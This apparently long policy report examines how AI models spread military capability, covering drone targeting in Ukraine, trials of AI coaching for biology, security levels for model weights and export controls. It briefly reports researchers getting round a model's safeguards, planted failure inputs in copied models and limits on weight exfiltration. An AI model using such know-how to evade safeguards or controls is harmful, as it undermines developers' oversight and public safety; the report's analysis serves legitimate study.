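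Russia relies more on other countries' models. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek and run them inside closed networks. This saves the cost of training a large model under sanctions. The results so far look modest. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, found that Russia used AI on the battlefield mainly to process data and had mixed success with other uses.

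### From a language model to a target list

Ukraine's experience shows in more detail what such processing requires. Ukrainian units exchange thousands of messages a day about Russian equipment, and listening posts intercept radio conversations. A system called Griselda turns speech into text, picks out places, units and types of equipment, links reports that refer to the same thing, and places the result on Delta, the army's shared digital map. A crew then flies a drone to the location to check. Griselda's founder, who has an interest in promoting the system, estimates that it removes 99 percent of the human labour.

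A good general model could now do the middle of this chain with little extra training. A military would still need the intercepted calls at the start, and the map on nearly every commander's tablet and the drone crew who check the report at the end. It would also have to decide who may order a strike based on that report.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that published models have already spread more of this ability than policymakers recognise. They say the debate about AI and weapons has concentrated on hypothetical help with biological or nuclear arms and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of personal information from websites and data brokers. An adversary can use such a model to draw conclusions about people, so they see it as a link between commercial data and lists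 of targets.

The article concludes that keeping weights secret does little good, because capable models are already public, an adversary can distil a closed one, and armies can do better on a given task with a small, specialised model than with a general one. The success of YOLOv5 on Russian drones, after the article appeared, fits the last point well.

Their claim about personal data is less convincing. A model retains only part of its training data, often inaccurately, and contains no current information about where people are. The article's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used to select targets in Gaza and which Khlaaf and colleagues link to a heavy civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of these systems is a general-purpose model, which they call a foundation model. The systems depended on a state's own surveillance of a population. A general-purpose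 model would make such data easier to search, but a government that had not carried out the surveillance would have little data to use.

Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that armies make themselves easier to attack when they adopt commercial models. The risk is greater with a copied model, because the original developer has the same weights and can look for inputs that make the model fail, and whoever supplied its training data may have planted such inputs.

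### Why some armies adopt faster

Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of new ways of fighting by how much money they require and how far an organisation has to change to adopt them. The money required depends especially on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and major organisational change. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet several long-established armed groups never adopted it, partly because it did not fit the way they were organised. When a method is cheap but requires major organisational change, Horowitz expects newer organisations to adopt it before older and richer ones.

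Drones in Ukraine follow this pattern quite closely. Volunteers in garages designed the Molniya, and the Russian state paid for mass production only after the drone had worked at the front. Private drone schools trained thousands of soldiers while the regular army lagged. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a unit that fights and teaches. The ministry modelled it partly on those schools and absorbed some of the best volunteer formations into it. Ukraine's speed likewise owed much to urgent need, civic groups and private companies, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*. The United States has far more money than either country, but its purchasing rules suit weapons that change slowly.

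AI also lowers one of the costs Horowitz identifies. Flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers learn to use automatic guidance in half an hour to a day. An army can therefore field the weapon widely without first training a corps of expert pilots. It still needs people to repair the drones, report failures and get the next version to the front.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe AI as a way to make predictions with little effort, using "prediction" broadly to mean filling in missing information. As prediction becomes easier, the data and judgement used alongside it become more valuable. By judgement, they mean deciding what matters and which mistakes are worse.

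| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | A machine can decide | People decide with a machine's help |
| **Poor data** | Automation comes too early | People have to decide |

Guidance in the last seconds of a drone's flight belongs in the top left, because the target is in the camera's view and the only aim is to hit it. The drone at Zaporizhzhia probably belongs in the bottom left, since it had a simple instruction and very little information about who was standing beside the tanks. Russia used it anyway, which suggests that an army may automate early if it doesn't mind the errors. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is more useful for predicting when automation will work well than when governments will choose it.

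Data gets worse in war because an enemy who learns what a model looks for will hide it or fake it. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false gun positions, and developers keep retraining their models in response. The holder of a copied model has to take on this retraining once the other side notices the model.

### How much of the work agents could do

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before AI models could work for hours on their own. Someone with a recent model can now use it for some of the adaptation work that used to need scarce engineers. It could write the software that connects a camera to a computer, adapt a program to a different chip, label pictures for a smaller vision model or convert intelligence reports into a digital map's format. Kimi K3 has already optimised chip code for a day without help. If agents can do most of this work, a stolen general-purpose model, unlike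 a set of aircraft drawings, would supply part of the workforce needed to use it.

How much time AI agents save depends on how much of the work is done on a computer. Suppose an army needs six months to field a stolen model, with three for software and data and three for field tests, training and approval. If agents did the software and data work ten times faster, the total would fall to 3.3 months. If the stolen model were eight months ahead of public models, the army's exclusive advantage would grow from two months to 4.7. The total could not fall below three months however fast the agents worked, because the tests, training and approval would take as long as before. A rival fielding a public model would save time in the same way, so the army's gain over that rival could be much smaller.

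Headquarters systems stand to gain the most because they are nearly all software and text. An intelligence service that already had intercepts and a digital map could perhaps build its own version of Griselda in days. Drones require more human work. Fitting ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit, to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month because each type needs manual adjustment. For a winged drone, the maker also has to work out the balance and camera position. An agent could suggest settings after each flight, but somebody still has to fly the drone and bring back the recording.

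Agents could also take over some judgement by drafting plans and ranking targets. More software does not settle whether a commander should accept the ranking, particularly when the model has never been used against that enemy. In wartime an army may use the model untested, as Russia seems to have done with its drones, and learn from the failures. At Alabuga, where new electronics can go from the assembly line to an attack within a week, faster programming would help only a little, because every jet engine still has to come from China.

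## Whether AI models can supply missing know-how for physical weapons

An AI agent cannot fly a test drone or cast an engine part, but it might be able to teach someone how. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that stolen plans fall short partly because they leave out tacit knowledge. If a model could teach its user what the plans omit, having the model's weights would help someone build physical weapons as well as software. The best evidence on this concerns biological weapons, because researchers can watch beginners attempt similar laboratory work with harmless material.

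### What earlier biological weapons programmes lacked

Governments and terrorist groups have pursued biological weapons with plenty of money and documents, and have usually achieved less than they hoped. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that collecting the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. For a later book with the same title, she interviewed former weapons scientists from both countries. The publisher's summary, on SAU Tech's bookshop site, describes developing these weapons as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a programme spent.

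Part of the reason is that the material is alive. Organisms behave unpredictably and react to how people handle them, so experience matters more than it does with a metal part. She attributes the rest to organisation. Scientists learn tricks from colleagues, which requires teams that stay together and managers who let people talk to one another. Secrecy makes both harder. One of her cases is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, which failed to make an effective biological weapon and killed people with nerve gas instead.

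Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes these obstacles. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argues that new tools require new expertise. That was true of earlier laboratory technology, but it is less clearly true of a chatbot, which can explain its own use. A model could also help keep know-how available after experts retire, as the makers of Fogbank did, but it could pass on only what they recorded or what it can work out.

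### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of AI coaching in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, as they would be for someone running a stolen copy of a model.

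Both groups took a four-hour course in using AI, then had 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety but nothing about the work itself. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

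Only four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
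| A typical task, from a model of all the results | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 85.5% probability that AI helps |

The brackets in the first row give the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. It runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold benefit but does not rule out a doubling.

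The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. Across all participants, the difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, a P value below 0.05. It met that threshold among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is weaker because people did not drop out at random. Hong and colleagues estimated the effect on a typical task after they had seen the results, so that estimate is also weaker evidence than the main comparison. The AI users tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

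The team had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells on their own, although specialists had expected this to be hard for beginners because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge seems easy to pick up from a video and a few weeks of practice.

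Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think that causing harm may mainly require the easier skills, and they cite the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year as evidence that many people can learn them. However, those students have teachers and a legal supply of materials, and the low completion rate in the trial suggests that combining several basic skills is much harder than learning one.

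The trial is weak evidence of what trained biologists could do with AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial also cannot show what a team could do in a year, with time to repeat failed steps. Every model used in it is now well over a year old.

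### How much of the failure was bad advice

When beginners using AI fail, the cause may be poor manual skill or a wrong answer from the model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried to separate the two by reviewing the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Participants in that task first had to choose the right components, which is computer work, and then assemble them by hand.

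Fewer people failed at the manual stage than the original data suggested. Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting components, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. However, many of the 56 had requested several components, and their notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people were following a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original data.

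If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the wrong components may also have been less careful at the bench. Better advice might therefore have doubled the number of successes at most, and 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers reasonably expect a new trial to show a larger benefit, but how much larger depends on the manual stage, which cannot be measured from the transcripts.

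### Written tests on which models beat experts

Models already outperformed specialists on some written tests when the trial began. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 52 percent for two more recent models, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the text-only questions from the same test, compared with about 21 percent for the experts.

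However, results depend on the format of the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which models had to explain, in their own words, how to fix faulty laboratory procedures. Every model in the comparison, including o3, scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

A second trial tested people working with AI models, but only on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners long biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but that comparison favours the beginners because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison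 between the two groups of beginners is more convincing, and it shows a far larger benefit than any in the laboratory trial.

Several things could explain the gap. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and selected the relevant facts, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong and describe it. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture. Beginners are also bad at telling good answers from poor ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. In the laboratory, people who used AI more did not do noticeably better.

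A single failure also matters more in laboratory work than on a written test, because every stage has to succeed. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If AI advice raised three of the stages to 90 percent but did nothing for the two that depend on manual skill, the chance would be 0.9³ × 0.5², or about 18 percent. A written test of those three stages would show near mastery, yet the project would still fail about four times out of five. Even so, 18 percent is about six times the original chance, and a group that is able to try again will not stop after one failure.

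### What Anthropic concluded about its own models

AI companies have to choose their safeguards before it is settled whether models can supply missing know-how. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

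In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It applied CB-1 as a precaution, writing that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed that threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the virology test that experts find difficult, but Anthropic does not regard such tests as sufficient by themselves.

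For the higher threshold, the company relied more on people. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The model's plans were over-optimistic and contained guessed figures and some errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This is a serious flaw in a model used as a coach, because the people who most need coaching are the least likely to notice its mistakes.

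In another exercise, Anthropic had teams of biologists and AI specialists plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant disease specialist from those of teams without one. The model had largely made up for the missing specialist in the written plans, but nobody grew plants to test them.

Anthropic's judgement most relevant to stolen weights dates from June 2026, when it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on previous models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy would be such an attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable, the version open to everyone, has stronger biology and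 cyber safeguards. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore also have the weights of the less restricted Mythos.

The company reached these verdicts on its own products, and outsiders have criticised its methods. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that a rewording in May 2026 made CB-2 harder to reach, because significant help no longer counts unless it can replace world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the newest model has not reached CB-2, but doubts that the company's methods would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

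*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines a model's contribution as the increase over what an adversary could achieve with other publicly available tools, which now include open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, scored above the human average on a virology troubleshooting test. Stealing a closed model therefore adds only the help it gives beyond what open-weight models already provide.

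### If the advice were perfect

Even if a future model made no mistakes and could process live video of its user's hands, the user would still need materials, equipment, practice and time.

The laboratory trial did not test whether participants could buy supplies and set up a laboratory, because its organisers did both for them. A real group would have to do both without attracting attention. For other weapons, obtaining materials and building facilities is usually the largest part of the job, as it was with the reactors and factories for the Soviet bomb.

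Good advice can shorten practice but not replace it. An AI model acting as a coach might help a beginner learn a manual technique in days instead of weeks. It could save much more time on judgement that takes people years to acquire, if the model has that judgement. But advice does not make experiments run faster, and each failure means waiting for the next attempt. Such obstacles seem to be why forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

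Machines may take over some of the manual work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run some biological design work, and that automated laboratories may follow. Equipment would then do work that now requires manual skill, and the holder of a stolen model would need access to that equipment.

Biology is probably a favourable case for AI coaching, since a model can learn laboratory technique from a huge published literature. Much less is public about how to build warheads and jet engines. Some of that know-how is secret, and some has never been written down, such as the judgement that one bomb designer could not put into a textbook. A model might rediscover part of it by reasoning, and a state could also train its copy of the model on records of its own tests. China has decades of such records for jet engines, but a country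 that has never built a jet engine would first have to produce its own records by building and testing engines, including ones that fail.

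## Guarding model weights and restricting their export

An army must obtain a model's weights before it can add whatever else it needs to use them. A government that wants to keep weights at home needs both security and export law. Security protects the weights from theft, including by spies, whom a licence requirement will not deter. Export law governs people who hold the weights lawfully and might send them abroad. Without it, a company could sell its model to the wrong customer, however well it guarded its data centre.

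### Five levels of security

In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND sorted security into five levels according to the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The study drew on interviews with about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
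|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; mass attacks with no particular target | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 such operations a year | 4 |
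| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The few operations such a state cares about most | 8 |

A security level describes everything that protects the weights, so one badly protected copy can make the other protections useless. Spending more on defence against hackers does not protect the weights from a disloyal employee.

The specialists largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which would need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies.

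Commercial model weights are hard to guard partly because they have to be in use. A government can lock a bomb design in a safe, but customers send requests to a popular model every second, so its weights have to be in the memory of many chips that the internet can reach at least indirectly. Under SL5, a company would keep every copy that is not serving customers on a completely isolated network, and even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

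Model weights are large files, so one proposal for protecting them is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Some of RAND's specialists considered this extremely useful and cheap, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. Both opinions can be right, depending on the number of users. The 10,000 agents in the earlier illustration write 500,000 tokens a second, and a token is about four bytes of text, so the service sends out about 2 megabytes a second. If the hardware allowed no more than that, a one-terabyte file would take almost six days to leave, instead of 13 minutes on a fast connection. A service with a million agents needs 100 times the traffic, and at that rate the same file could leave in less than an hour and a half. The limit therefore works best on machines with few users, such as those that hold an unreleased model.

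### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

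Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic's own documents support the main finding. Faisal reports that the company wrote in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, and that no leading developer met that standard.

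The gap was also there by design. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described its new security measures as protection against non-state attackers. In May of that year, it amended its safety policy so that the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders rather than only those working for a state. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall a little short of SL3, which fits the reported rating.

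SL3 protection is worthwhile because a criminal group could afford to run one copy of a large model. But criminals have no air force or intelligence service to connect the model to. States have the chips, data and trained staff to turn a copy into military capability, and SL3 is not meant to stop them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the companies are trying to improve their security by recruiting from the American intelligence services, in OpenAI's case reportedly from the CIA. Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive material. These measures could slow the development of new models. She also wants the government to share classified assessments of the threat.

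Because stricter security slows development, each company has a reason to adopt less of it than the public would want. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of the best public models, and stricter security would set it back by one month. The company would certainly lose an eighth of its lead, perhaps to a rival that had not taken the same precaution. In return, it would reduce the risk of a theft whose worst consequences would fall on other people. A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove the disadvantage of acting first. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

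RAND's scale covers only weights, and AI companies now have other secrets that a state would want. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that American officials saw no immediate or widespread danger. A mathematical discovery is explicit knowledge and may fit on a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for days would not delay it.

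### The record of leaks and thefts

In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recalled. Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had given to approved researchers, appeared online in March 2023. A model that the French company Mistral had given to early customers appeared in January 2024. Both leaks therefore came from people who had received a copy lawfully.

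The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights as of December 2025. A year later, Faisal's article on the two companies' security warns at length about theft but names no case.

That record is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public. A stolen model is also easier to hide than a stolen weapon design. The Soviet Union had to set off an explosion to test its copied bomb, but an intelligence service can test a copied model in secret, and the owner still has the original.

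In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". Such a definition can make companies take a theft seriously, but only after they notice it.

Misuse of a hosted model is a different problem, because the user can access the model but does not hold the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The lapse was serious because, for eleven months, contractors used a model with fewer restrictions than the public had. But the weights were still on machines that Anthropic controlled, so it could filter every later conversation.

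### The American rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law can treat that as an export to the employee's country.

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied this system to model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not cover open-weight models. If a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier illustration, a training run of that size would take 10,000 chips a little over a year. The rule therefore focused on the files that would save a recipient the most work. Foreigners could still use the same models over the internet, where the owner could monitor how they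 were used.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before it had much chance to work. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

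Such a rule would have limited how many lawful copies existed outside the United States, and where. This would have been useful, even though it would not have stopped hackers, because the leaks of 2023 and 2024 both came from lawful copies.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A year later the same administration went much further. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, but only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Fable.

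The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

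Mayer Brown considers the directive new in two ways. First, the directive treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights. American regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Second, the directive treated use over the internet as an export, although the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now.

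The directive also applied to every foreign person, although one of its two legal grounds was a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Anthropic says the danger was small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. One was Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. All the models tested could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly argues that the directive achieved little because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available throughout.

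Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it is consistent with how soon the government lifted the controls. The argument also covers only what the Amazon researchers had got out of Fable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the method had exposed those abilities to Fable's users, a short suspension would have been easy to justify.

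Anthropic used the 18 days to train a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The suspension inconvenienced customers, but the government and the company could reverse it. Because Anthropic still controlled the models, they could act first and examine the evidence afterwards. If a foreign service had already copied the weights, the directive would have shut out Anthropic's lawful customers without affecting the foreign service.

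### China's draft of October 2026

China's draft, Announcement No. 48, takes almost the opposite approach to the June directive. It would control the transfer of a model's technology, but it excludes hosted access, so a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese company's model over the internet. It also excludes technology that is already public.

The draft would cover any model that met at least one of three tests: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the top ten models. Kimi K3 meets the second test, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but may well fall short of the first because it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, or about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token for K3. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold of 2025, Moonshot would have had to train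 it on about 160 trillion tokens. That is several times what developers of large open models have usually reported, though later training by trial and error adds to the total.

A test based on rank keeps up with progress because a top ten always contains ten models. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But under a rank test, a developer cannot be sure during training whether its model will be in the top ten, since that depends on what its competitors release.

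The draft would not affect K3, which anyone can already download. For the next large Chinese model, whether the final rule counts uploading it as an export will matter more than the exact thresholds. If uploading counts, the Chinese government can decide model by model what the rest of the world may have; otherwise, a developer can avoid the control by publishing the model. The comment period closed on 15 November 2026, and the draft has no legal force until the government issues a final version.

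| | US rule, January 2025 | US directive, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the export | Sending weights abroad | Any transfer of the model, and any foreign person's access to it | Transferring the model's technology |
| Models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ training operations | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet any one of three tests |
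| Hosted use by foreigners | Allowed | Needed a licence | Allowed |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not affected | Not covered |
| Outcome | Not enforced; rescission announced in May 2025 | Lifted after 18 days | Draft; comments closed on 15 November 2026 |

The American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft apply controls where a mistake can't be undone. The June directive mainly restricted uses that an owner can monitor and stop. A government may still have good reason to restrict access, for instance when an unrestricted model could immediately help foreign hackers. But if it has limited money and political support for controls, it should use them first to keep custody of the weights.

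### Why the law leaves published weights alone

American export regulations do not apply to most information that its owner has already published. The practical reason is that a licence can bind only people who need the licence holder's cooperation, and once thousands of people have their own copies of K3, a foreign army can get it from any of them.

The US government has had trouble restricting software exports before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann after his email encryption software spread abroad. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls. According to the article in Foreign Policy In Focus, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed in 2013 to restrict software for breaking into computers. The definition was so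 vague that it also covered ordinary security testing, and the Commerce Department had to withdraw its proposed rule.

The article concludes from these cases that controls can work for chips, which are physical objects from a few manufacturers, but not for models, which anyone can send in seconds. This conclusion is too broad, because the comparison with encryption fits open-weight models, which have to be controlled before publication, but not closed ones. The encryption controls failed because the mathematics was public and many people could program it. Only one company and a few partners hold the weights of a closed model, and they are usually large businesses that obey the law. The speed at which the weights can be sent matters only after one of these companies has released them.

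Controlling weights before publication raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts very rarely let the government require permission to publish. In 1999 and 2000 two federal appeals courts held that the source code of encryption programs was protected speech, although one later withdrew its ruling to rehear the case. Developers of open models could argue that weights are speech too, but their argument would be weaker, because programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, and nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion weights. Still, researchers do publish weights so that others can study and criticise their work, which is close to what free speech is meant to protect. A government could probably defend a narrow rule for models proven to be seriously dangerous more easily than a general requirement to get a licence before publishing weights.

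### The argument over open release in 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement of Anthropic's position that the company had never called for such a ban. He argued that it would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about the dangers he fears most. It would restrict legitimate American businesses, and hackers and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. The most dangerous Chinese model might be one that its developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security services.

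A ban on using the models in the United States would not limit the spread of military capability to foreign armies, which could still download them. It might protect American companies from flaws that a foreign developer had hidden in the weights.

Restricting release would bear directly on that problem. The case for it is that nobody can withdraw model weights once they are released, which Amodei accepts is part of the reason open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. He disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he says, an attacker with a capable model might be able to act quickly with easily available materials, while a defence against a new virus takes years even in the best case.

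The first argument against restricting open weights is that they have benefits. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and agrees with the letter that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. In a 2024 study of open models, the US government advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended gathering evidence. An American restriction would also not stop Chinese developers, who already publish the strongest open models. It might only reduce the number of good alternatives to Chinese models.

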